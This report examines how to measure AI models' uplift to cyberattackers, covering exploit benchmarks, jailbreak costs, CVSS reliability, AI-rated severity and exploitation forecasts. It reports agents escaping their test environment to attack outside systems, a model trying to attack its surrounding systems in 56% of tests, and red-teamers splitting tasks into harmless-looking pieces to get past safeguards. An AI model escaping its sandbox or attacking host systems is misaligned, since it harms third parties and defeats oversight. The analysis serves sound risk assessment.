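Models that find flaws about equally often can differ widely in what they can do with them. For the Claude Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic gave three of its models about 830 entry points into open-source programs and told them to find a flaw and develop it as far as they could. Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 found a flaw in 79.4%, 80.0% and 78.7% of trials. They reached the top grade, control over what the program does next, 4, 13 and 17 times respectively.

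For an attacker who already had Opus 5, a jailbreak that fully unlocked Mythos 5.1 would have barely improved their ability to find flaws, but it would have given them about four times as many of the most serious exploits. A rediscovery test would have put the uplift near zero because it measures only the ability to find flaws, not to exploit them. The seventeen exploits of this kind from Mythos 5.1 still covered only 2% of the targets, and Anthropic was testing its own models.

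### How an exploitation test works

To measure exploitation separately, a tester gives every model the same known flaw. Each model gets a vulnerable copy of the program, a description of the flaw, and either the patch or an input that triggers the flaw. It must then produce a defined effect in an isolated environment. The usual goal is code execution, which means running code the attacker chose where the system should not allow it.

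Many older benchmarks tested only whether a model could trigger a crash. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, point out that a proof of concept shows only that someone can reach or reproduce a flaw, not that an attacker could do harm with it. The newer tests estimate the chance of turning a known flaw into a working exploit, which is only one step in an attack.

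The isolation has failed at least once. In July 2026, according to Lbath and colleagues, agents that OpenAI was evaluating used an unknown flaw to leave their test environment and attacked several outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 flaws. OpenAI then used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to test whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of exploiting the assigned flaw. With its safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. A tester who checks only the final result could mistake such an attack for a successful exploit of the assigned flaw.

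### ExploitBench: how far a model gets

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested models on 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The models got the patch for each flaw, so the test covers n-days. V8's defences stayed on, as they are for real users. The researchers divided exploitation into 16 steps, from reaching the flawed code to code execution, and a program checked each step. Each model had three attempts per flaw, with up to 300 turns (rounds of reasoning plus one action) per attempt, and got credit for every step it completed in any attempt.

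CAISI ran its own version with the developers' external filters switched off. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the share of all available steps that each model completed.

| Model | Steps completed | Access in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | Selected organisations |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | Public, with filters |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | Public, with filters |
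| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | Open weights |

The 16.5-point gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 understates how much they differ in finishing exploits, because a model given the patch nearly always completes the first steps. In Lee and Brumley's main runs, Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws, and none of the eight public models achieved it on any. GPT-5.5 did so once, when the researchers ran it in OpenAI's own coding tool.

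Mythos Preview cost about $204 per attempt, so its 123 attempts cost roughly $25,000, or about $1,400 for each flaw it exploited. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws. The comparison is loose, since a researcher may write an exploit and earn nothing if someone else submits one first. But it suggests that such a model would save money even for attackers who could write the exploit themselves.

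Claude Haiku 4.5 had matched the exploit demonstration in Amazon's June report, but on ExploitBench it triggered only 5 of the 41 flaws in the main runs and got no further with any of them.

### ExploitGym: 898 flaws

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) collected 520 flaws in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the models got an input that triggers it but did not get the patch. They had two hours and one attempt per flaw, with external safeguards off. To succeed, a model had to run code that retrieved a secret value, and an AI judge had to agree that the model had used the given flaw.

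In the main runs, the researchers also switched off the target's standard defences. They then repeated each model's successes with the defences on.

| Model | Given flaw, defences off | Any flaw, defences off | Given flaw, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 |

Mythos Preview's result is 31% higher than GPT-5.5's in the first column of results, 8% higher in the second and more than double in the third. The numbers in the second column are larger because the models often noticed a different flaw that was easier to exploit and used that instead. An attacker could use any flaw but would usually face the defences, and no column combines these two conditions.

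The overlap between models gives a better estimate of uplift than their totals. GPT-5.5 exploited 91 of the 157 flaws that Mythos Preview exploited. Mythos Preview would therefore have added 66 exploits, or 42% of its total, for an attacker who already had GPT-5.5 without its filters, and 56 for an attacker who had every other model in the test. Some of the difference between models is luck, as in the finding tests, because each model had only one attempt per flaw.

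The time limit, by contrast, hid more of the stronger model's ability. Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about half an hour, but when the researchers extended the limit to six hours, Mythos Preview was still producing new exploits well past two. Lee and Brumley object to time limits because such limits also penalise models whose providers serve them slowly.

Nobody knows how many of the 898 flaws an attacker could exploit, so the 157 successes could be more than 17% of what was possible. All runs combined, including the longer ones, exploited 239 flaws. Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview trials itself, with Claude as the only judge. Human experts audited 58 exploits and found that Claude had wrongly accepted two that used an unrelated flaw, so any bias in the judging is probably small.

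### Newer models and memorised answers

Scores rose quickly over the summer. These come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, again with production safeguards off.

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | 20 V8 flaws from June–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.4% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 30.3% | 5.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Not given | 30.4% | Not given |
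| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 22.0% | Not given |

OpenAI built the last test because it worried that the models had seen the older flaws in training. Astra's drop from 100% to 39.0% is large, because a perfect score on ExploitBench implies code execution on every flaw. Memorisation may not explain all of the drop, since the new test also covers official Chrome releases and OpenAI warns that some of the 20 flaws may not allow code execution. GPT-5.6 Sol's drop is harder to interpret because ExploitBench normally gives credit for partial progress, while the new test counts only code execution. Sol's score rose to 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits.

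ExploitBench can no longer measure how much stronger the next model is. Other benchmarks had the same problem in the spring. According to the research group Epoch AI, scores on several benchmarks used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were so close to the maximum that they hid a large gap in exploit development. Anthropic released its next model, Mythos 5.2, on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

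### From a gap in scores to a gap in attacks

How much a better score helps an attacker depends on how many flaws the attacker has to work with. With defences on, Mythos Preview exploited 5.0% of the ExploitGym flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 2.3%. Suppose an attacker needs one working exploit for a target, and each model has an independent chance of exploiting each flaw at its ExploitGym rate. With 10 flaws, the chance of at least one exploit is 40% with Mythos Preview and 21% with GPT-5.5. With 100 flaws, it is 99% and 91%, so the stronger model adds much less. Since AI has made flaws easier to find, some attackers may already be closer to having 100 flaws than 10. These figures overstate both models' chances if the flaws in one product share the same defences, because a model that fails against a defence once will probably fail against it again.

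Lbath and colleagues caution that benchmark scores do not establish what a system has achieved on real software. They also found no noticeable change by November 2026 in the time between a flaw's disclosure and the first attacks. An attacker with an exploit must still reach the target, move through the network and avoid detection.

The UK AI Security Institute tests some of these later stages with simulated networks. One of them, The Last Ones, copies a small corporate network of about 20 machines. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack's 32 steps. The model starts with access to the network. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, reports that Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

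By July, the best American models averaged 28.5 steps, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Chinese model Kimi K3, whose developer was about to release its weights, averaged 17 and finished once in ten attempts. GLM-5.2 averaged 11. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 achieved code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the best models did so on 20 on average. So a model that cannot break a hardened browser can still take over a weakly defended office network. A jailbreak that unlocks better exploit writing may add little for attackers who target such networks.

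No defenders were active in these simulations. UK AISI and CAISI add that the network had no defensive tools, that the model faced no penalty for setting off an alert, and that the designers had deliberately left a route through the network. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each step, 19% of attempts would get through 32 steps without being stopped (0.95³²). A model that finishes 70% of the time without defenders would then finish about 14% of the time.

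Models may also be improving more slowly at evading detection than at finding and exploiting flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests models for developers, compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on short exercises. Astra scored 100% and Sol 85% on finding and exploiting flaws, but they scored 52% and 51% on evading detection. Irregular also reported that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

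### What a jailbroken model keeps

Nearly all these scores are for models running without their external safeguards, which is not the access a jailbreak gives. If a jailbreak unlocked a model as strong as Mythos Preview with no loss of ability, the gain over GLM-5.2 would be 35.8 points on CAISI's figures. GLM-5.2 is a realistic baseline for almost anyone because its weights are public and it refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks CAISI used to test its safeguards.

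The gain over GPT-5.5 would be only 16.5 points, but only an attacker who can get past OpenAI's filters could use that baseline. When Wang and colleagues switched the filters back on, they blocked GPT-5.5 before its first action in 88.2% of cases, and the model made no progress towards an exploit in the rest.

If the jailbreak costs the model a fraction L of its score, the gain becomes

gain = (1 − L) × 57.2 − baseline score

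The advantage over an unfiltered GPT-5.5 disappears when L reaches 29%, and the advantage over GLM-5.2 at 63%. These thresholds are rough because a score of 40 may not represent the same skills in two models, but the advantage depends heavily on L.

The evidence on L is thin. CAISI sent 30 openly malicious hacking requests to GLM-5.2, with and without the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreak tended to reduce the relevant detail in the answers. However, CAISI counted relevant keywords and did not check whether the answers would work. The requests were also single questions, while building an exploit can take hundreds of turns. An attacker may not need a jailbreak anyway, because GLM-5.2 helped build exploits when nobody stated a malicious purpose, though it refused most of the openly malicious requests.

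Hiding the purpose from a better-protected model makes the model less useful to an attacker, because it can't plan for a goal it doesn't know. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards. The company's testers spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws, but they never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.

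In ten sessions, Fable 5.1 gave partial help after the work was split into harmless-looking pieces that didn't show it the target or the objective. Six sessions produced no working exploit. In the other four, a weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models would do about as well on their own, which would make the uplift close to zero. Running the weaker model alone on the same four tasks would test this prediction.

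Scores measured without safeguards can also be too low, because switching off external filters does not remove the refusals a model learned in training. GPT-5.4 declined 36 of the ExploitGym tasks. Someone who trained those refusals away might get better results from the model than the testers did.

### People with and without a model

Trajectory Labs' testers used a model, but Trajectory Labs had no control group. The benchmarks compare models working alone. Neither kind of test measures how much more a person can do with the model than without it.

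Help during the task can change how the models rank. Lee and Brumley repeated their test with automatic prompts that urged a model to keep going or to submit what it had. With these prompts, GPT-5.5 reached a first usable building block for an exploit on 22 flaws, up from 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on only 8, down from 16, partly because more of its runs ended in technical errors. A skilled person would intervene more intelligently than a fixed prompt. Wang and colleagues also note that sophisticated attackers could finish an exploit that a model left incomplete, which both benchmarks would count as a failure to achieve code execution. The benchmarks may therefore understate uplift for experts. They could overstate it for novices, who might interrupt a run that would have succeeded or be unable to set up the tools.

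A controlled trial could measure this directly. The organisers would recruit people at several skill levels, such as computer science students, working security testers and experienced exploit developers, and randomly assign those at each level to one of four groups:

- public information and ordinary security tools, without AI;
- the same, plus the best open-weight model;
- the same, plus the stronger model, reached through the jailbreak;
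- the same, plus the stronger model with its safeguards off.

The difference between the second and third groups' results is the uplift from the jailbreak. The fourth group shows how much ability the model loses when jailbroken. Everyone would get the same flaws, all newer than the models' training data, in isolated copies of the software with the defences on. Some of the flaws should be impossible to exploit, because attackers also lose time on such flaws. The organisers would record whether each person produced a reliable exploit, how long it took and how much the model cost to run.

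The number of participants depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from p₀ to p₁, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

If the model raises success from 20% to 50%, 36 people per group are enough. If it raises success from 20% to 30%, the trial needs about 290 per group for each skill level the organisers want to assess separately. Few organisers could recruit that many experienced exploit developers. They could reduce the number by giving each person several flaws, some with the model and some without, and comparing that person's results with and without it. They would have to randomise the order, because people learn from the first flaw how to approach the second.

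## How well severity scores hold up

The tests so far measure whether a model can find a flaw and attack it, but not how much damage the flaw would allow. Most security teams rate this with CVSS, a severity scale from 0 to 10. Many claims about AI depend on such ratings. In May 2026, Anthropic announced that it and its partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Many ratings of this kind come from the model itself.

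### How a base score is built

FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains CVSS. In version 3.1, an assessor answers eight questions about a flaw, and each answer except the one on scope has a fixed weight. The table shows the answers for a flaw that lets an attacker do full damage over the network, with no login and no action by the victim.

| Metric | Question | Answer | Weight |
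|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | From where can an attacker reach the flaw? | Network | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity | Must conditions outside the attacker's control hold? | No (low) | 0.77 |
| Privileges required | What access does the attacker need beforehand? | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction | Must someone else do something? | No | 0.85 |
| Scope | Does the damage spread beyond the flawed component's own security boundary? | No | Selects the formula |
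| Confidentiality | How much data can the attacker read? | High | 0.56 |
| Integrity | How much can the attacker alter? | High | 0.56 |
| Availability | How far can the attacker shut the system down? | High | 0.56 |

The first four answers give the exploitability part of the score, and the last three give the impact part:

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)³] ≈ 5.87

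The sum is 9.76, which CVSS rounds up to 9.8. Scores of 9.0 or more are rated critical, 7.0 to 8.9 high, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, and below 4.0 low. If the victim had to click on something, the score would fall to 8.8 and the flaw would be rated high instead of critical. A flaw that does no damage scores 0, even if it is easy to exploit.

Dirty Pipe, a Linux flaw from 2022, scores 7.8 because the attacker needs an account on the machine. Copy Fail gave attackers the same kind of access. The score does not reflect that most of the world's web servers run Linux.

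Version 4.0, released in November 2023, split some of the questions. Attack complexity now covers only the defences an attacker must get around, and a new metric, attack requirements, covers other conditions that must hold. User interaction now separates attacks that only need the victim to visit a page from those that need a more specific action. Assessors found scope confusing, so FIRST replaced it with separate ratings for damage to the flawed system and to other systems. It also dropped the formula in favour of a table of scores based on expert rankings. The example above scores 9.3 in the new version if the damage stays within the flawed system.

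In both versions of CVSS, the base score covers only qualities of a flaw that don't change over time or between users. It leaves out how many systems have the flaw, whether a patch or an exploit exists, and who knows about it. Optional scores cover some of this, but in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023), only 55% of the users surveyed used them at work.

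### How often assessors disagree

Wunder and colleagues asked 196 people who use CVSS professionally to rate four common security problems each, out of a set of eight. They focused on attack vector, user interaction and scope, because assessors can judge these with little knowledge of the particular software. Agreement was still poor. In stored cross-site scripting, one of the eight problems, an attacker plants code in a web page and the code runs for every visitor. Only 58% answered that this flaw requires user interaction, although the official examples count visiting the page as interaction. Assessors split about 60 to 40 on scope for every flaw the researchers checked.

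Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same problems again, and 68% of them changed at least one severity rating. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed. Half the repeated problems were missing safeguards rather than flaws an attacker could use directly. CVSS handles missing safeguards badly, but the share of ratings that changed is almost the same without them. A rating can also change because of a trivial difference in score, since 6.9 is medium and 7.0 is high.

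Years of experience with CVSS did not affect accuracy. People who consulted the official documentation while scoring did better, but 30% of the participants had never read it. Better guidance could therefore reduce the disagreement.

Organisations also disagree about how severe the same flaw is. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, compared scores in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the US government's catalogue of CVEs, with those from the organisations that assign the CVE numbers. Their main data run to January 2025. Of the 43,997 flaws that both had scored, 26,931 (61%) had different scores.

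Some of these differences are legitimate. A Linux distributor may switch on a protection that the original software lacks, which makes the same flaw harder to exploit in its product. Zhang and colleagues also asked two analysts who had carried out an attack on runC, a program that runs software containers, to score the flaw. Counting theirs, the five assessments gave four different sets of answers, mostly because the assessors disagreed about the attack's complexity and the access it required. The resulting scores range from 7.5 to 8.6, which are all rated high, so this dispute would not have changed the rating. Many other disputes involve scores closer to the boundary between two ratings.

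Agreement with the NVD seems to have improved. Before February 2025, 48% of the organisations typically differed from the NVD on at least one answer, and since then 16% have. Zhang and colleagues suggest that better descriptions of flaws may explain the change. However, this comparison counts a flaw as agreed whenever the NVD has published no score for it. The NVD has had a large backlog since early 2024, so some of the apparent agreement may come from flaws it has not scored.

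Such checks will now be rarer. On 15 April 2026, NIST (2026), the standards agency that runs the NVD, stopped trying to analyse every CVE because submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025. It gives priority to certain groups, including critical software and flaws that attackers are known to have used. It also no longer routinely adds its own score when the organisation that assigned the CVE number has supplied one. The only published score for an AI-discovered flaw in a minor open-source library may now come from one organisation, often the software's maker.

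### Scores and real attacks

Even if every assessor agreed, a high score might not predict an attack. Allodi and Massacci (2013) tested this in *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?*, using a method from medicine. Researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer by comparing the habits of cancer patients with those of similar people without the disease. Allodi and Massacci took flaws that the security firm Symantec had seen attackers exploit, and checked whether high CVSS scores were more common among them than among comparable flaws, controlling for the type of damage, the software and the year. They repeated the sampling 400 times. The comparison flaws came from the NVD, from a public collection of exploits, and from exploit kits sold on criminal markets.

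Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci found that fixing a flaw just because it had a high severity score reduced the risk of attack by a negligible amount. In the 2014 version of their paper, "Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies", they called this equivalent to picking flaws to fix at random. The presence of an exploit on criminal markets was a much better guide to which flaws to fix.

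The study used version 2 of CVSS. It recorded only attacks that Symantec could detect, so it probably missed most espionage. It also controlled for the type of damage, which removes part of what the score measures. The study is good evidence against patching by score alone, but weaker evidence that severity is irrelevant to attackers.

The rarity of attacks also limits what any severity score could predict. VulnCheck counted attacks on only about 1.3% of flaws, so even a perfect measure of damage would give high ratings to many flaws that nobody ever attacks.

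Spring, Hatleback and colleagues argued in *Time to Change the CVSS?* (2021) and an earlier paper that the CVSS formula is neither empirically nor theoretically justified. The formula turns ranked labels into numbers and multiplies them. Low attack complexity gets a weight of 0.77 and high complexity gets 0.44, but ranking the two labels does not show that low should count 1.75 times as much as high. Spring and colleagues also objected that the score ignores consequences for human life, which matters for flaws in medical devices.

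NIST later tested part of this criticism. In *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, Mell, Spring and colleagues compared the formula with the judgements of the people who maintain CVSS and found that it closely matched their judgements. The scores are therefore not arbitrary, but this result does not show that the maintainers' judgements match the harm that flaws cause.

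Defenders of CVSS reply that its critics test it on a task it wasn't designed for. FIRST's documentation says to use the score as a measure of severity, not risk, and to consider other factors when ranking threats. On this view, Allodi and Massacci showed only that severity and the likelihood of attack are different, which FIRST had never denied. A flaw that allows complete control of a server is severe even if no attacker exploits it.

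This is a fair defence of the standard, but it does not justify how people use it. In Wunder and colleagues' survey, 59% used CVSS to decide what to fix first and 56% used it in risk assessments. Payment-card rules have required merchants to have no flaws that score 4.0 or more. Stenberg has heard of contracts that require companies to handle scanner alerts, which are often triggered by CVSS scores, within a fixed number of days. He explains that the curl project has replaced CVSS with its own four-level scale. Tools that deal with attacks directly include EPSS, which forecasts exploitation, and the KEV catalogues, which list flaws already exploited.

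### When a model rates its own finds

An AI model may also assign a severity rating to a flaw that does not exist. Since April 2026, Anthropic has given selected organisations access to Mythos Preview for defensive work under Project Glasswing, and has also scanned open-source software itself. Outside security firms check a sample of what the model finds.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports on 1,752 open-source findings that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from outside firms, confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) kept a rating of high or critical. The other 493 confirmed vulnerabilities were less severe than the model had estimated.

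The figures published on 2 November look much better. Anthropic (2026) compares Claude's severity ratings with the firms' ratings for 1,868 findings on its disclosure dashboard.

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

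Claude's severity ratings matched the firms' exactly in 88.0% of cases. Of the 1,430 findings that Claude rated high or critical, the firms kept 1,373 (96%) in those two bands. Claude's critical ratings were less reliable, since the firms kept only 170 of 302 as critical.

The rise from 62.4% to 96% is probably not all improvement. The May figure includes finds that turned out not to be real, and without them it would be 69%. The November table covers only finds on the ledger of flaws that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, fewer than a third as many as the 6,376 finds the firms had reviewed by then. Anthropic reports the most severe flaws first, so a find that a firm had downgraded was less likely to be included. Later Claude models may also rate severity better than Mythos Preview did, but the published totals do not separate the models.

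Software maintainers agreed with the model much less often than the firms did. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that among the finds on Anthropic's ledger rated by both Claude and the maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity does not say how many finds had both ratings, and his employer, VulnCheck, sells vulnerability data. Anthropic says the ratings differ because maintainers apply project-specific rules that Claude cannot see.

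Maintainers usually know whether an attacker can reach the flawed code in practice, which matters to attackers too. But maintainers may also be tempted to play down mistakes in their own software. The true severity of many vulnerabilities probably lies between the two ratings, but closer to the maintainer's when the dispute is about how people use the software.

Garrity also doubts Anthropic's figure for the share of finds that are real, since the ledger contained more withdrawn or duplicate entries than fixed flaws. This is weak evidence because, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), an entry also counts as withdrawn if someone edited its details and the find received a new entry.

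A project's own standards can change the result considerably, as they did for curl. According to Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Mythos's report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. One was the low-severity flaw that Mythos found in May, three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explains, and the other was an ordinary bug.

In November, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects sent curl another 45 claimed vulnerabilities, this time rating only one as medium and the other 44 as low. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the maintainers confirmed five, all low, and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs at all, and the last report was completely wrong, because its suggested patch would have created the flaw it described. The model had mostly found real mistakes but too often classified them as vulnerabilities.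 However, curl had recently raised its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability, so some of the 36 might have counted a year earlier.

Curl is also an unusually hard target. Its code has had decades of review and testing, and Stenberg noted in *curl up 2026 summary* that its developers had not published a high-severity flaw since October 2023. A scan of less carefully maintained software would probably find more serious flaws, so curl's low confirmation rates should not be applied to every project.

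### What severity adds to an estimate of marginal risk

In the formula for marginal risk, a severity score mostly helps estimate h, the harm from a successful attack. If attackers already know about the flaw a jailbreak finds and can exploit it equally well, the jailbreak adds no risk, even if the flaw scores 9.8. Log4Shell has kept its base score of 10.0 since December 2021, but a jailbreak that finds it today rates CJS-0.

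The exploitability half of the score gives a little information about P, the chance that an attempt succeeds, because attacks that need a password or a careless click fail more often. But attack complexity in CVSS does not measure how hard an exploit is to write, and the strongest models differ most from the rest in their ability to write exploits. A flaw can have low attack complexity and still take a skilled team weeks to exploit the first time.

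An analyst also cannot use the score as h in the formula. A flaw rated 8 does not do twice the harm of one rated 4, and the same score can apply to a program on a hundred machines or on a billion. Estimating harm requires knowing how many systems are exposed and what they are used for. The score is more useful for sorting. If a jailbroken model finds hundreds of flaws, testers could check the most severe first to see whether other models find them too.

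Evaluators should not rely on the model's own severity ratings. At the rates in Anthropic's May report, about 38 of every 100 finds that the model rated high or critical would lose that rating on review. Ignoring everything below high would also be a mistake, because the reviewing firms raised the ratings of 35 of the 404 finds that Claude had rated medium. Published scores usually rate each flaw alone, so two medium flaws that together give an attacker control of a system can both end up near the bottom of a list ranked by severity.

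## Records and forecasts of exploitation

A severity score describes the damage a flaw could do, not whether anyone will attack it. Catalogues list flaws that attackers have already used, and forecasts estimate which ones they will use next. Both help estimate N, the number of attempted attacks in the formula for marginal risk.

### What gets a flaw onto a list

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has kept a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) since November 2021. The directive that created it, *BOD 22-01*, also requires federal agencies to fix the listed flaws. According to SecurityWeek, a flaw needs a CVE number, reliable evidence of real attacks and a clear remedy, such as a patch, to be listed. The catalogue covers only products that matter to the US government or critical infrastructure (Mell and Spring, 2025, *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*).

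VulnCheck's catalogue covers many more suppliers than CISA's. Some of its evidence comes from canaries, vulnerable machines that the company puts online to see who attacks them. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the canaries recorded attacks on 61 of the flaws VulnCheck added in the first half of 2026. CISA had listed only 12 of those.

CISA's list has large gaps because its remit is narrower. Mosk found that, of the flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026 that attackers had used, CISA had listed 72% of those in products from 13 large US firms but only 6% of those in products from Chinese firms. Many of the Chinese products were routers and cameras, which criminals take over in large numbers.

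The share of all CVEs that attackers have exploited therefore depends on which record is used. The figures below come from Mell and Spring, Mosk, and *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023), the paper on version 3 of the forecasting system EPSS. The second share is based on a total of about 318,000 published CVEs, the count in June 2026.

| Record | What counts | Flaws | Share of CVEs |
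|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's catalogue, December 2024 | Reliable evidence of real attacks, within CISA's remit | 1,228 | 0.5% |
| CISA's and VulnCheck's catalogues combined, October 2026 | Public reports of exploitation | 5,718 | Just under 2% |
| Attack sensors, July 2016 to December 2022 | Any attempt, successful or not | 12,243 | 6.4% |

The sensor figure includes attempts against machines without the flaw, so it overstates successful attacks. The combined catalogues are probably the best starting point for estimating harm, but they miss unreported attacks.

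VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of new CVEs grew by 45%. The additions equaled 1.4% of the number of new CVEs, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (VulnCheck, 2026) shows that 148 of the 495 had had a CVE number for more than a year, so 1.4% is not the chance that attackers will use a new flaw.

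Garrity found that attackers had used AI-found flaws at about the same rate (1.3%) as flaws in general (1.4%), but the two rates are not directly comparable because only the first is the share of one fixed group of flaws. About 200 of the CVEs published in the first half of 2026, or roughly 0.6%, reached VulnCheck's catalogue of exploited flaws within 31 days. The AI-found flaws had no such time limit, so this comparison is imperfect too, but attackers may have used them somewhat more often than other new flaws. With only 14 cases, the true rate for AI-found flaws could plausibly be between 0.7% and 2.2%. A higher rate would not show that AI finds more dangerous flaws, since researchers often point AI tools at widely used software, which attackers also prefer.

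### Why attacks go unrecorded

An attack enters a catalogue only if someone notices it, works out which flaw the attacker used and reports it. Most sensors look for known signatures. Jacobs and colleagues point out that a sensor misses an attack if nobody has written a signature for it, as is usual with a zero-day. Sensors also tend to sit at the edge of company networks, so they detect few attacks on factory equipment, medical devices or cars.

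The records also depend on who is looking for exploitation. In Garrity's data, 79 sources were each the first to report at least one exploited flaw. Patchstack and Wordfence, which assign many of the CVE numbers for WordPress plugins, were the first to report 90 of the 495 flaws. Website-management software such as WordPress accounted for a third of the new entries. Attackers target these products heavily, but more people also monitor them.

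The date on which CISA adds a vulnerability to its catalogue shows when evidence of exploitation surfaced, not when the attacks began. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) reports that CISA updates the catalogue by hand, usually on US working days, so an attack discovered at a weekend may not appear for two or three days. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* claims that the company's evidence often predates CISA's by days, months or even years.

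Some publicly known flaws have no record in the CVE List, so software that reads only that list misses them. On 5 October 2026, Empirical Security, the company that develops the EPSS model, counted at least 1,983 CVE numbers that were public but had no published record.

These gaps matter most when an attacker uses a secret flaw against a few chosen victims. A spy who breaks into ten companies may trigger none of the many sensors that a criminal would trigger by scanning the whole internet.

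### How EPSS makes a forecast

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives a daily estimate of the chance that someone will try to exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. FIRST, the association that maintains CVSS, publishes the scores for free. The first version covered a year, but the security teams involved found 30 days more useful because it matches their patching schedules.

Version 3, described by Jacobs and colleagues, used 1,477 variables for each CVE. These included the supplier, the flaw's type and age, its CVSS metric values, words in its description, mentions on Twitter and the number of references in its public record. Others recorded whether security tools could scan for the flaw and whether anyone had published exploit code. The exploit-code variables had the most influence on the score as a group, but the most influential single variable was the number of references.

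The developers trained the model on attack records from four networks of sensors. The model consists of decision trees built one after another, each correcting errors in the earlier ones. For each CVE, it learns to predict whether any sensor will record an attempt to exploit it, even a failed one.

EPSS does not use the sensors' history of past attacks as an input. Its developers tried this and found that the model then gave low scores to almost any flaw without a recorded attack, which defeated the purpose of forecasting. EPSS can therefore give a low score to a flaw that attackers are already using, and FIRST says that evidence of an attack should override the score. Version 3 did use some evidence of past attacks, since one of its inputs was whether a flaw was listed in CISA's catalogue.

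Jacobs and colleagues tested the model on attacks in December 2022. Coverage, or recall, is the share of attacked flaws that a company following a given rule would have fixed. Efficiency, or precision, is the share of all the flaws it would have fixed that attackers tried to use.

| Rule for what to fix | Share of CVEs to fix | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 9.1 or more | About 15% | 33.5% | 6.1% |
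| Highest EPSS scores, same amount of work | About 15% | 90.4% | 24.1% |
| EPSS score of 0.36 or more | 3.5% | 67.8% | 78.5% |
| CISA's catalogue | 0.5% | 5.9% | 53.2% |

Lowering the CVSS threshold covers more of the attacked flaws but creates far more work. Fixing every CVE with a score of 7 or more would have covered 82.1% of the attacked flaws, but meant fixing 58.1% of all CVEs. EPSS reached about the same coverage by fixing 7.3% of CVEs. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* reports a similar advantage for version 4, released in March 2025. The CVSS rule required fixing 50.7% of CVEs, while EPSS required fixing 6% for about the same coverage.

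EPSS version 5 replaced the previous version on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the model's ranking score rose from 0.514 to 0.633 on the same data, where 1 is perfect and a random ranking would get about 0.025. The developers also adjusted the probabilities to match observed attack rates more closely and improved how the system recognises published exploit code. These are the developers' own results, and they do not show how well the model handles flaws found by AI.

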